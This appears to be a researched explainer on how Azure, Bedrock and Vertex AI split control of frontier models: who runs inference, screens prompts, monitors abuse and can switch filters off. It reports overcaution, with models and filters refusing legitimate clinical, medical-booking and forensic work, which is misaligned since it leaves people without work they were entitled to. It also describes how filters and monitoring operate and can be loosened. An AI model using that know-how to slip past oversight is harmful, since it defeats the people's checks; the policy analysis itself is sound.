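# Who controls a frontier AI model hosted by Microsoft, Amazon or Google

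## What does it mean for a cloud company to host a frontier model?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Few companies can train one. Many organisations that use these models never deal with the company that trained the model. They rent access from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which already sell them computing and storage (cloud companies of this size are called "hyperscalers"). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

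### The model and what surrounds it

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights or parameters, and a program that does arithmetic with them. In training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the program and adjusts the weights little by little until the program predicts text well. Further rounds of training favour the kinds of answer the developer wants, including refusals of some requests. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock foundation model information* defines a foundation model in similar terms, by its many parameters and the mass of varied data behind them. (AWS is Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business.)

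Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. The computer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to work out a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | text so far; weights)

A model generates its answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text and repeating the calculation until the answer is complete. Every calculation uses the same weights, so whoever runs inference needs a copy of them on its machines. Anyone who can add to the text can steer the answer without access to the weights.

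A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that an application places before the user's message. A bank might use one to limit its assistant to questions about accounts and stop it from giving investment advice. The model follows these instructions because it was trained to.

Other controls operate outside the model. A content filter is separate software that checks the prompt going in and the answer coming out, and blocks or flags harmful content. It usually relies on a classifier, a smaller model that labels text as harmful or harmless. In abuse monitoring, software or human reviewers check traffic for customers who break the rules. Account rules determine who may send requests and how many.

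To someone using the application, a refusal from the model and a block by the filter can look alike. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* traces refusals to the model maker's safety training, the maker's usage policy and Amazon's own abuse detection. Police analysts reading threats, health workers processing notes on a crisis and content moderators can all run into refusals during legitimate work. The owner of a filter can loosen it with a setting, but no setting in a cloud account removes a refusal that comes from training. A clearer prompt sometimes avoids that kind of refusal.

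Two cybersecurity products that OpenAI offers through Amazon illustrate the difference between changing a model and changing the safeguards around it. AWS describes Daybreak Red as specially trained for vulnerability research and reproducing exploits. It describes Daybreak Blue as GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model that AWS also sells separately, with safeguards adjusted for defensive security work. Based on that description, OpenAI appears to have changed the weights for Daybreak Red and mainly the safeguards for Daybreak Blue.

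### Lab, cloud host, customer and end user

Shopify, whose software runs online shops, offers its merchants an AI assistant named Sidekick. Google Cloud quotes a Shopify director who credits the assistant to the combination of Claude and Google's platform. Sidekick involves four parties. Anthropic is the lab, which trained the model. Google is the cloud host, which offers the model through its cloud. Shopify is the customer, which buys access to the model and builds a product with it. The customer normally writes the system prompt. The merchants are the end users, who can use Sidekick without knowing about Anthropic's or Google's role.

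"Hosting" a model can describe two arrangements. In a host-operated service, the cloud company runs the inference, while in a lab-operated service the lab runs it, even if the cloud company owns the building and chips and bills the customer. Claude is available in both forms, and Google sells both a "Google managed" version and an "Anthropic managed" one. Microsoft states that Anthropic operates the inference for Claude on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but describes the OpenAI models there as "Microsoft-hosted".

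### The three platforms

Microsoft sells models through Microsoft Foundry. Product names change often, but *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) still used this one in late November. Foundry labels OpenAI's models Azure OpenAI. Microsoft divides the Foundry catalogue into models "sold directly by Azure", which include every Azure OpenAI model and a selection from other developers, and models from partners and the community. Microsoft bills for the directly sold models, supports them and covers them with its own service guarantees. Its terms classify the rest as "Non-Microsoft Products".

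Amazon's platform, Amazon Bedrock, carries more than 100 models from Amazon and other developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) describes it as the channel through which AWS sells Claude to its enterprise customers. A model can have several hosts at once, each with its own controls. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is on both Bedrock and Azure.

Google's platform was called Vertex AI until 22 April 2026, when it became part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) called the change a significant rebranding. Customers still say Vertex AI, Anthropic's code library for the Google-managed service still has "Vertex" in its name, and the old name remains the handier term. Google Cloud lists Claude, Mistral's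 models and xAI's Grok alongside Google's own Gemini models, so Google, like Amazon, competes with labs whose models it sells.

### Why customers buy through a cloud

Microsoft says that corporate AI projects stall over procurement, governance, networking and data, and seldom over the quality of the model. A company that already uses Azure can use Claude with its existing account, logins and access rules, and the charge appears as one line on its Azure bill. Google makes the same offer. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Cloud expands Claude support on Agent Platform* that customers can apply the access policies, network controls and logging tools they already use for other Google services. A security department that has already approved the cloud therefore has much less to examine than it would with a new supplier.

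Existing contracts also encourage customers to buy through a cloud company. Large customers often commit to spending a certain amount with a cloud company over a fixed period, and Claude bought through Azure or Google counts towards that commitment. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* quotes one customer who says this helped to make the choice "an easy decision".

Some customers must keep their data within a country or region, by law or by their own policy, and cloud companies charge extra for this option. Microsoft launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens for processing anywhere in the world and $11 for processing within the United States. For the version of Claude that Google runs, Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* lists the same 10% surcharge for keeping requests within the United States, the European Union or a single Google region. Customers that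 require a single region must also accept an older model, because the newest Claude model in Google's single-region service is Sonnet 4.6.

All of this comes from companies with something to sell, and the customers they quote are satisfied ones. The growth in Anthropic's cloud revenue suggests that many buyers do find the convenience real, but the cloud companies' sales forces also contributed to that growth. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), drawing on Reuters' reporting, describes a confidential prospectus in which Anthropic said that selling through Amazon, Google and Microsoft gave it a reach into existing customers that no single organisation could easily reproduce.

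None of these reasons requires the cloud company to run the model. The customer who found the decision easy had bought the Anthropic-managed version, and liked getting new Claude features on the first day while paying through Google. A customer can therefore get convenient billing from one company while another controls the model.

### Seven powers over a deployed model

"Control" covers several powers, and different companies can hold them. The customer instructs the model day to day through the system prompt, within limits set by the following seven powers.

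1. Training the model. This fixes what the model can do and which requests it tends to refuse, and it belongs first of all to the lab. AWS warns its customers that refusals vary from one model family to another and even between versions within a family. Hosts also sell tools for customising some models, which can give the customer a small part in the training.

2. Filtering prompts and answers. When GPT-6 Astra reached Azure in September 2026, Microsoft presented alignment as OpenAI's work on the model itself, and content filtering as one of the protections that Foundry adds around it. Microsoft also left customers responsible for choosing and configuring the controls that suit their own use. A filter can thus have one company as its supplier and another deciding how strict it is.

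3. Writing the usage policy, the rules on what a customer may do with the model. On Bedrock each lab has its own policy and AWS has one too. AWS names law enforcement, surveillance, facial recognition, predictive policing and automated profiling among the uses that labs may restrict. Some of the restrictions are absolute. For others the customer can ask the lab for an exception.

4. Reading the traffic. Prompts and answers are the most direct evidence of misuse, so a company that cannot see them has a hard time detecting it. Google governs the handling of data for the version of Claude that it runs. Anthropic's recommendation to customers of that version is to keep at least the last 30 days of logs themselves, so that they can investigate possible misuse.

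5. Admitting and suspending customers. Microsoft applies its own eligibility criteria to an experimental OpenAI model that operates a mouse and keyboard, and a customer with access to other restricted models must still apply for this one. The gate can also be the lab's. Anthropic forbids certain resellers to resell its products, and Google Cloud's *Request predictions with Claude models* warns that a customer whose Google billing account is in the hands of such a reseller will be unable to enable Claude.

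6. Changing the version served. One product name can cover several sets of weights. Microsoft's catalogue lists two versions of gpt-5-chat, from August and October 2025, and the later one drew on specialised data to improve its answers in conversations about mental health. Microsoft labels both as previews, and its stated practice is to move every customer of a preview model to a newer version in time. An application could begin to answer distressed people differently although its maker had not altered a line of code.

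7. Withdrawing the model. For the Claude models that it runs, Google sets the retirement dates, and these can differ from the dates on Anthropic's own service. A version may therefore stay available on a cloud after the lab has retired it, or disappear from the cloud sooner.

A model that reliably does what it is told gives power to whoever can instruct and restrict it, including anyone who means to abuse that power. It therefore matters whether the lab, the cloud host or the customer has that control. When a lab offers its model through another company's cloud, which of these seven powers does the lab keep, and are they enough to govern how the model behaves?

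## Who runs each step of a request on Azure, Bedrock and Vertex AI?

Suppose an insurer's program sends a model a claim letter and a photograph of a damaged car, and asks for a summary. Before the summary comes back, someone has to check that the program is allowed to use the model, screen the letter and photograph, run the model, screen the summary and charge for the work. One company can do all of this, or two can split the steps. The split matters for the seven powers because a company can directly block or read a request only on machines it operates.

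The cloud host runs the model when a customer buys OpenAI's models from Azure, Claude through Amazon Bedrock, or the Google-managed version of Claude on Vertex AI. Anthropic runs the model when a customer uses Claude in Microsoft Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product from Bedrock. The companies rewrote their descriptions of these services several times in 2026, so a description from May could be out of date by November.

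### OpenAI's models on Azure

The insurer first sets up a deployment in its Azure account to give its program an address for one model. Microsoft checks the program's credentials when a request arrives at that address. Microsoft describes the next steps in a data-handling article about the models it sells directly. It last revised the article on 3 October 2025, and that version was still online on 1 May 2026.

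Microsoft's content filter, Guardrails, checks the prompt for harmful content as part of serving the request. The model writes the summary on machines in Microsoft's Azure environment, and Guardrails checks the summary too. A separate abuse-monitoring system looks for signs of repeated misuse, and any human reviewers are Microsoft employees.

OpenAI takes no part in these steps. According to Microsoft, the models do not interact with any service OpenAI operates, and OpenAI does not receive the prompts or answers. If a customer chooses a "Global" deployment, the request may go to any region where Microsoft runs the model, but Microsoft remains the operator.

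Microsoft operates the model and holds a working copy of the weights. OpenAI affects the insurer's summary through the training it did before Microsoft received the model. According to Microsoft, OpenAI has no technical way to see this request or intervene while Azure handles it. OpenAI can exert further influence only through its agreements with Microsoft.

### Claude on Amazon Bedrock

On Bedrock, AWS checks the caller. As of 25 November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists three ways for a program to prove its identity. AWS can act for the program under a standing role that the customer's administrator sets up, the program can get temporary credentials through the customer's login system, or it can present a bearer token, a string that works for whoever holds it. The temporary credentials and the token expire after 12 hours at most.

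AWS also sets access criteria for each model. Any Bedrock customer can use Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1, but customers must be verified to use Mythos 5.1, which has limited availability. The default quota is 2 million input tokens a minute. A customer can ask AWS for up to 5 million without Anthropic's approval, which implies that Anthropic has a say in larger quotas even though it does not run Bedrock.

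AWS screens for one kind of content on its own behalf, which is child sexual abuse material in images. Its software checks the images a customer sends, including the insurer's photograph, and those a model produces. If it finds any such material, AWS may block the request, examine the image and report it to the authorities, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* of 4 November 2026.

On Bedrock, the model runs in an AWS account that the lab cannot access. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, as of 15 April 2026, describes a dedicated deployment account for each lab. Anthropic, for example, supplies its model to AWS, which installs it in the account for Anthropic's models.

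AWS calls the design of the machines "zero operator access". It introduced the term for Mantle, the software that runs inference on Bedrock, in AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, a post of December 2025. On most computer services an engineer can log in to a server to find out why it is misbehaving, and may see customers' data while doing so. AWS says it removed the means of doing this from Mantle:

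- It left out the usual tools for logging in remotely, including SSH, the standard program for the purpose. Engineers manage the machines through automated systems.
- Every update to the inference software needs a digital signature, which AWS's systems verify before installing it.
- A security chip records measurements of the software on each machine and signs them, a procedure known as attestation. Another system can then confirm that the machine is running approved software. This covers the services that handle the weights and the prompts.
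- Prompts travel to Mantle in encrypted form.

AWS concludes that no operator from AWS, the customer or the lab can reach the customer's data. Anthropic goes further and says its staff have no access to the inference infrastructure at all, so they cannot log in to investigate a strange answer or repair a safeguard.

Bedrock has two endpoints, or addresses for requests, one of which is called bedrock-mantle. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, as of 22 August 2026, both endpoints run on Mantle, so the protected design covers every Bedrock model. That includes Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which AWS does not serve through bedrock-mantle.

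The "operator" in "zero operator access" is a person, so the design does not stop software from examining prompts. In its November documentation, AWS also makes zero operator access subject to its abuse detection, including the search for child abuse images. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with some exemptions, and its staff may read what a classifier flags. AWS does not pass the stored material on to Anthropic, so Anthropic's employees cannot see it.

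On 16 June 2026, AWS documentation still described a setting that let Bedrock share customers' data with labs, and access to certain models required it. By 23 October, AWS's *Data retention* described the setting as "legacy" and said it no longer led to any sharing.

This is AWS's own account, and the December post mentions no outside audit and no way for customers to check Mantle's measurements. The post's promise is to customers about their data. The ban on logging in should also protect the weights while Mantle is using them, but the post doesn't cover who at AWS can access the stored copies, which a lab would presumably want to know.

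### Claude on Vertex AI

Google divides the work in much the same way for the version of Claude it manages. As of 10 November 2026, Anthropic tells customers that their program needs Google Cloud credentials and a role that lets it request predictions. Google checks both, runs the model, sets the quotas and sends the invoice. The customer has no servers to set up. Google Cloud described the service on 29 September 2026 as "fully managed and serverless".

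In a July 2026 post advertising its control of inference to banks, hospitals and governments, Google Cloud called inference the hardest layer to control, because prompts, answers and the model's intermediate calculations all pass through it. Inference is also hard for Anthropic to control, because although it trained the model, Google operates the machines that run those calculations.

Google adds a classifier for child abuse images, according to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, as of 4 December 2026. It checks images in requests but not the model's output. When it flags a suspected image, it cancels the request and returns a message that gives prohibited content as the reason. The message has status code 200, which normally signals success, so a program that checks only the status code would miss the block.

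A lab can receive customers' prompts and answers even when the cloud host operates the model. As of 25 August 2026, Google Cloud required customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, and said that Anthropic had asked for this. Google and Amazon both operated Fable 5 for their customers, but according to the October documentation, Anthropic received no traffic from Amazon's service.

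### The filters "shipped" with Claude

Google describes its image classifier as separate from the trust and safety filters "shipped directly with Anthropic's models". Neither Google nor Anthropic, in its guides to the Google-managed service and Bedrock, explains what those filters are or how they run. There is also no documentation of who can update them or switch them off on host-operated platforms.

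Most likely, Anthropic supplies classifiers along with the weights, and the host runs them next to the model. This fits the word "shipped". It also fits Bedrock, where Anthropic cannot reach the machines and tells customers that they can keep sensitive applications entirely inside AWS's security boundary. A filter that had to send every prompt to Anthropic's servers would break that assurance. It would also seem to conflict with the "in-boundary data processing" that Google Cloud was advertising for its service on 17 November 2026.

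Google's phrase could also loosely describe refusals that Anthropic trained into the model. This is less likely because Google says elsewhere in the document that filters act as a barrier to harmful output and do not directly influence the model's behaviour, and a trained refusal is part of that behaviour.

AWS is similarly unclear about Fable 5 and 5.1. It refers to traffic that a classifier has flagged but does not name the company that built the classifier. On 26 July 2026, Google Cloud wrote that "Google and Model Providers" used classifiers and other tools to investigate stored traffic from the most capable models. A month later, it named only Google. That passage is about searching stored traffic, so it does not establish who runs a filter that can stop an answer in progress.

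If someone discovers a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, Anthropic can train its classifier to catch it and install the new version on its own service itself. On Bedrock, if the likeliest reading is right, the new version would have to go through AWS's process for signing and installing software, and no published figure shows how long that takes. As a rough comparison, Anthropic says new features follow Amazon's release schedule on Bedrock but typically reach the AWS service that Anthropic operates on the day they come out. Urgent safety updates may well move faster, but the companies have not published a commitment that they do.

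### Claude in Microsoft Foundry

Claude on Azure at first ran entirely on Anthropic's machines. In documentation of 18 November 2025, Anthropic called this preview version a commercial integration for billing and access through Azure. In June 2026, Microsoft and Anthropic added a version that runs in Azure's data centres. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, describes it as running in Azure but "operated by Anthropic".

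The insurer's program now proves its identity to Microsoft, either with an API key, which works like a password for programs, or through Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations. Mythos models accept only Entra ID. The request then goes to a service that Anthropic runs. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, as of 26 November 2026, each answer carries two tracking numbers, one from Microsoft's gateway. A customer who reports a fault should give both so that support staff can trace the request through both companies' systems.

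Anthropic's service can run in two places, and the customer chooses between them when setting up the model:

- Under "Hosted on Azure", Anthropic runs inference on Microsoft's infrastructure. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported in June, from Microsoft's documentation, that Azure's machines receive the request, handle the API and run the graphics processors that do the inference.
- Under "Hosted on Anthropic", all of this happens on Anthropic's infrastructure, and the data may leave Azure.

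Anthropic is the operator in both cases. In its June launch post, Microsoft also named Anthropic as the data processor (in data-protection law, the company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf) and as the company that guarantees the level of service. Normally, when customers rent a model from Microsoft's catalogue without managing servers, Microsoft is the data processor and does not share prompts or answers with the lab, according to its *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* of 18 June 2026, which covers the older version of the Foundry website. A customer's data can therefore go to different companies depending on which model they choose from the Azure catalogue.

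Every Fable and Mythos model in Foundry runs only on Anthropic's infrastructure. A customer who picks Fable 5.2 from the Azure catalogue, logs in through Microsoft and pays through Azure sends prompts to machines that Microsoft does not operate.

Anthropic has not published a reason for running some of the models it offers through Microsoft only on its own infrastructure. A shortage of suitable machines or unfinished engineering would explain it as well as caution would. There is little sign that Anthropic is keeping only its best models out of other companies' data centers, since the older, less capable Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also run only on Anthropic's infrastructure, while the newer Opus 5.5 runs on both Anthropic's and Microsoft's. Amazon and Google run Fable and Mythos models themselves, so Anthropic does let cloud companies hold those weights. In June Anthropic said it aimed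 to offer the same models and features on both its own and Microsoft's infrastructure over time.

On 19 May 2026, Microsoft told customers in an article to set up their own content safety checks because Foundry had no built-in content filter for Claude. By 12 June, Microsoft had reorganised the article and removed that statement. The removal does not show that Microsoft had added a filter.

Anthropic's role is clearer on Azure than on Bedrock or Vertex AI. In the November guide, Anthropic says that its safety systems flag content for its staff to review, and that its classifiers' scores go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure even when inference runs on Azure. Anthropic therefore runs classifiers on this traffic and receives the results. The guide doesn't specify whether a classifier can stop an answer in progress or only flag it for later review.

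Some customers worried about how flagged content was handled. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that content flagged for Anthropic's review could leave Azure even under the Azure-hosted option, and that Claude had no European data zone. It quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry. By November, Anthropic was telling customers that it stores flagged content from the Azure-hosted option on Azure's infrastructure. That addresses part of the complaint, but Anthropic still reviews the content, and the only data zone available is in the United States.

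### Claude Platform on AWS

Claude Platform on AWS makes the separation between the two companies' work most visible, because Anthropic documents the handover step by step. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, as of 13 November 2026, describes the following sequence:

1. The insurer's program signs its request with AWS credentials. The program computes the signature with a secret key and does not send the key itself along with the request. An API key from AWS also works.
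2. AWS looks up whether this program has permission to run inference in the customer's workspace, a subdivision of its account.
3. AWS's gateway obtains a web token, a short signed statement of who is calling, and forwards it to Anthropic. The customer must switch on this function beforehand, because AWS disables it by default.
4. Anthropic runs the model and returns the answer. It also sets the limits on how much the customer may use.
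5. AWS charges for the usage through its marketplace, on the customer's ordinary AWS bill.

AWS controls access and billing, and Anthropic runs everything in between. AWS could refuse a caller at step 2, and it can record that a request took place. The guide does not mention a content filter from either company, but Anthropic's usual safeguards presumably apply, since it operates this service as it does its own API.

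The location of the machines changed during the year. At the launch in May, Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* said that Anthropic would process customers' data outside AWS's boundary, and InfoQ (2026) reported the same. On 27 June AWS was still warning that inference might go to Anthropic's primary cloud. For workspaces created since 18 September 2026, Anthropic runs inference and stores content on AWS's infrastructure. Anthropic continued to operate the service after this change, so customers can infer little about who controls the model from the fact that it runs on AWS.

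AWS compared Claude Platform on AWS with Bedrock on 14 May 2026. It called Claude Platform on AWS a third-party offering that AWS's security certifications and audits do not cover, and told customers to make their own checks. It recommended Bedrock to organisations that need AWS to run inference or to be the only company processing their data.

Verified customers can get Mythos on Bedrock, where Anthropic cannot reach the machines. Anthropic has more control on Claude Platform on AWS, but its November list of models for that platform includes Fable 5.2 and no Mythos model. For Mythos on Bedrock, Anthropic evidently relies more on controlling who gets the model and on AWS's protections than on running the servers itself.

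Anthropic also manages a version of Claude offered through Google Cloud, as an alternative to the Vertex AI service described above. It follows the same pattern as Claude Platform on AWS. According to Anthropic, as of 23 November 2026, customers log in with their Google Cloud accounts, inference runs on Google Cloud and Google bills them.

### The five arrangements compared

"Undocumented" in the table refers to the way Anthropic's filters run. The dates are those of the most recent documents for each arrangement.

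| Arrangement | Checks the caller | Screens the prompt | Holds the weights and runs inference | Screens the answer | Bills the customer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft, with Guardrails | Microsoft | Microsoft, with Guardrails | Microsoft | May 2026 |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, for child abuse images; Anthropic's filters undocumented | AWS | AWS, for child abuse images; Anthropic's filters undocumented | AWS | November 2026 |
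| Claude on Vertex AI, Google managed | Google | Google, for child abuse images; Anthropic's filters undocumented | Google | Anthropic's filters undocumented | Google | December 2026 |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Anthropic flags content; blocking not described | Anthropic, on Azure's or its own infrastructure; Fable and Mythos only on its own | Anthropic flags content; blocking not described | Microsoft, through Azure Marketplace, with Anthropic as seller | November 2026 |
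| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS, which then passes a token to Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic | Anthropic, on AWS's infrastructure for workspaces created since 18 September 2026 | Presumably Anthropic | AWS, through AWS Marketplace | November 2026 |

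## Who sets the content filter, and who can have it turned off?

Microsoft supplies the content filter for OpenAI's models on Azure, sets its default strength and decides which customers may turn it off. Anthropic decides which customers get looser safeguards for Claude on Azure. A security team that uses both models through one Azure account may therefore need permission from two companies to do the same work.

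### How Azure's filter works

The classifiers in Guardrails check each prompt and answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each category as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft publishes a definition of every level. In the violence category, a bloody scene in a novel rates low, instructions for attacking someone rate medium, and terrorist propaganda rates high.

A threshold fixes the lowest rating that the filter blocks. Microsoft sets it at medium by default for all four harms, in prompts and answers alike. Customers can change each category separately, and they can treat prompts differently from answers. A crisis helpline, for instance, might accept disturbing messages from callers but hold the model's replies to a strict standard. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists five settings:

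| Setting | What the filter blocks | Who can choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high | Everything rated low or above | Any customer |
| Medium and high (the default) | Everything rated medium or above | Any customer |
| High only | Only what it rates high | Any customer |
| Annotate only | Nothing, but the customer's program still receives the ratings | Customers with Microsoft's approval |
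| No filters | Nothing | Customers with Microsoft's approval |

Microsoft's newer guides make these settings easy to get wrong. In its overview of Guardrails, Microsoft labels the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high threshold "most restrictive", which is backwards because the low threshold catches everything from low severity upwards. In its setup instructions, Microsoft advises customers to start restrictive by choosing higher thresholds, then adjust them downward. A customer who followed this advice would start with the loosest setting and tighten it.

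Any customer can switch several additional detectors on or off. The detectors for jailbreaks, copyrighted text such as song lyrics, and code copied from public repositories are on by default. The detector for indirect attacks, in which someone hides instructions for the model inside a document, is off by default. So are two detectors still in preview, which look for personal information and for claims that the customer's source documents do not support.

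In October 2024, Microsoft still had the jailbreak and copyright detectors off unless a customer turned them on. It later turned them on by default, which made the standard service stricter without OpenAI having to retrain anything.

Customers store their settings as a named guardrail and attach it to a model. A program can also specify a different guardrail for a single text request, so a hospital could use one for its public website and another for its doctors. If an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) has its own guardrail, that guardrail entirely replaces the model's. An administrator may therefore set a strict filter on a model while a colleague's agent uses the same model with a looser one.

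When the filter blocks a prompt, the customer's program gets an error. When it blocks an answer, the program usually gets an empty reply with "content_filter" as the reason, or a reply that breaks off if the text was arriving piece by piece. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, and the response includes an error message. A customer who needs every answer checked has to write their program to check for that message.

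The filter covers the models that Microsoft sells directly, including OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok, except for some audio models. It does not cover Claude, which Anthropic sells through Azure's marketplace.

### Getting Microsoft's approval

Microsoft classes turning the filter partly or fully off as a Limited Access feature. It offers this only to customers and partners "managed by a Microsoft account team" or enrolled in an eligible program. An account team is the Microsoft employees who look after a particular customer. A customer without an account team has no obvious way to get one, because Microsoft said in a 2025 list of answers about Limited Access that it could not accept requests to become a managed customer. It still invited other customers to apply in case an eligibility program opened up.

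According to the same answers, applicants to Microsoft must use an email address from their organisation and choose their intended use from a list. An approval covers only that use. Microsoft aims to reply within 5 to 10 business days.

Changing abuse monitoring requires a separate application. Microsoft may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models, which it does not name. In an email shared in 坂井's (2025) thread, *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application*, Microsoft's "Cognitive Services Gating Team" promises a review within about 10 business days. If a customer gets permission to change the content filter but not abuse monitoring, Microsoft would let harmful content through the filter but continue to look for signs of misuse.

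OpenAI has no visible part in these decisions. Microsoft says it sets the eligibility criteria itself, and in 2024 Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* made access to the service subject to "Microsoft's sole discretion". A private agreement between the companies could still give OpenAI a veto or limit approvals, though Microsoft's published rules don't mention one. The rules also don't give the number of customers with the filter off, so outsiders cannot tell whether this is a rare exception or routine for large companies.

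Refusals are easier to find, because some applicants have complained on Microsoft's public Q&A forum. Rahimi (2023), in *Data Science*, described a financial technology company whose application Microsoft declined with the reason "UNMANAGED CUSTOMER". A Microsoft employee replied that a managed customer is one on Microsoft's Managed Account List, and guessed that the restriction exists because modified filters are more likely to be misused.

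Microsoft gave later applicants much the same answer. In *Managed customers*, Hussein (2025) wanted the filter off because responses were taking 50 seconds to begin. Hussein belonged to Microsoft's program for startups and had a customer manager there, but Microsoft replied only "Unmanaged". In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, nonplasmic (2025) reported a refusal but gave no reason. In May 2026 Bell, who had opened the thread *Azure OpenAI API* (2026), reported that Microsoft had turned down a startup that handles sensitive data. Microsoft again gave the reason as "Unmanaged" and added that it was not accepting applications for managed status.

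The rule may also put off organisations before they apply. *Configuring content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* (Garcia Munoz, 2024) describes a project to help a non-profit build chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. The filter caught some of the non-profit's material, and according to Microsoft's documentation, becoming a managed customer was impossible.

These cases cannot show how often Microsoft refuses applications, because people whose applications succeed have little reason to post about it. In the three cases where the applicant quoted a reason for refusal, it concerned the applicant's commercial relationship with Microsoft, not the intended use. This test has some merit, because Microsoft knows its managed customers, can call them if something looks wrong, and does not have to investigate thousands of strangers. But it also means that a small clinic's supplier cannot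 get its plan reviewed, however careful the plan is, while a large company with a careless plan can.

### A psychiatrist's notes at each setting

Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, described a firm that had a working transcription and documentation tool for doctors and wanted to extend it to psychologists and psychiatrists, whose notes have to record whether a patient has considered suicide. Azure's content filter blocked even routine phrases such as "no self-injury intentions".

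At the default threshold, the filter blocks self-harm content rated medium or high. Under Microsoft's definitions, a clinical note about a patient's suicidal thoughts could be allowed or blocked. Medical contexts count as safe, and a personal account of self-harm that includes seeking professional help rates low. But wishes or fantasies about suicide rate medium, and the note describes them. If the classifier gives more weight to the subject than to the medical setting, it will block the note.

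The firm can then choose "high only" for self-harm without asking anyone. It needs to change the setting for both prompts and answers, since a summary repeats what is in the notes. Notes rated medium should now pass. The high category includes looking for ways to commit suicide and instructions for writing a goodbye letter, so a note that a patient had researched a lethal dose might still be blocked.

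Even this step may not help much, because a customer can choose the threshold but can't control how the classifier rates a text. Müller had already set up custom filters and reduced filtering in the other categories as far as Microsoft allowed, and the routine phrases still didn't get through. Müller's post doesn't give the exact threshold for self-harm, so the setting may have been wrong. Bell reported that the startup's filter blocked only content rated high, yet it stopped a prompt in which Bell could find nothing that deserved that rating. Removing every passage that might cause offence made no difference.

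The remaining step is to apply. Müller had asked for an exception, and support staff said they had forwarded the request, but nothing had changed. A forum moderator working for Microsoft replied that Azure supports narrow exceptions for tightly controlled clinical systems. Microsoft generally expects these systems to have, among other things, a contract covering health data, verified identities for clinicians and a full audit log, according to the moderator. The moderator added that Microsoft does not support removing self-harm protection completely on general-purpose services. That conflicts with the documentation, under which approved customers get full control over all four categories. The documentation is the better guide, since forum moderators don't decide applications.

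With approval, "annotate only" would probably suit the firm best. Every note would go through, and the firm's program would still receive the severity ratings, which it could use to alert a clinician. This option isn't available for agents, so an approved customer who builds the tool as an agent has to choose between blocking and not checking at all.

The same filter applies to police records. Axon sells police forces Draft One, a tool that uses Azure OpenAI to draft officers' reports, according to Microsoft's *Axon enhances public safety and cuts report-writing time in half* (2024). Microsoft's definitions are especially unhelpful for this work because they place stalking, and any potential reference to sex involving a minor, at high severity. If the classifier follows those definitions, it will block many stalking and child abuse cases when a firm summarises police files, even at the loosest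 setting open to everyone. The firm would need Microsoft's approval to process them.

JDA (2026) reports similar trouble in *Azure AI Foundry Agent*. JDA worked for a forensic engineering firm whose files describe forklift accidents and other workplace injuries. The filter blocked its searches as violent even though the firm had set every category to "LOW". That could mean the low threshold, which is the strictest setting on offer, in which case Microsoft's labels may have misled the firm. It could also mean "lowest blocking", another customer's name for the high-only setting. The Microsoft moderator who replied did not ask which the firm meant, and said that only managed-customer approval would remove the remaining protection.

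### What remains when the filter is off

The refusals that OpenAI trained into the model remain, though a system prompt explaining that the users are clinicians may avoid some of them.

It is often hard to tell whether a refusal comes from training. In *Azure OpenAI*, Yoshioka (2025) had turned off all content filters, but GPT-4.1 still would not respond to the Japanese word for dorayaki, a filled pancake. It accepted the same word in a different Japanese script. A Microsoft moderator thought the model's own refusal behaviour was the likely cause. The model's apology fits that explanation, but the service also marked the response as incomplete. A trained refusal is normally a complete answer, so some other safeguard may have been involved.

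Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, had a similar problem with requests to book medical appointments, after choosing the loosest filter settings for violence and self-harm. One moderator suggested GPT-5.1 or 5.2 because GPT-5.4 models seemed more restrictive, which would suggest that the refusals came from the model's training. But according to another reply, moving the model to a different Azure region solved the problem, which training would not explain if both regions ran the same weights.

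The moderator also recommended applying to Microsoft to have the filter disabled. If the refusals did come from training, disabling the filter would not have stopped them, and only OpenAI could have changed the model. A customer can therefore spend weeks seeking Microsoft's approval and still get the same refusals.

OpenAI's safety training has to work without the filter, because Microsoft can turn the filter off for a customer that OpenAI has not vetted and, as far as the published rules go, may not know about. For that customer, the model's trained refusals are the main safeguard acting on the answer itself.

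### Filters on Bedrock and Vertex AI

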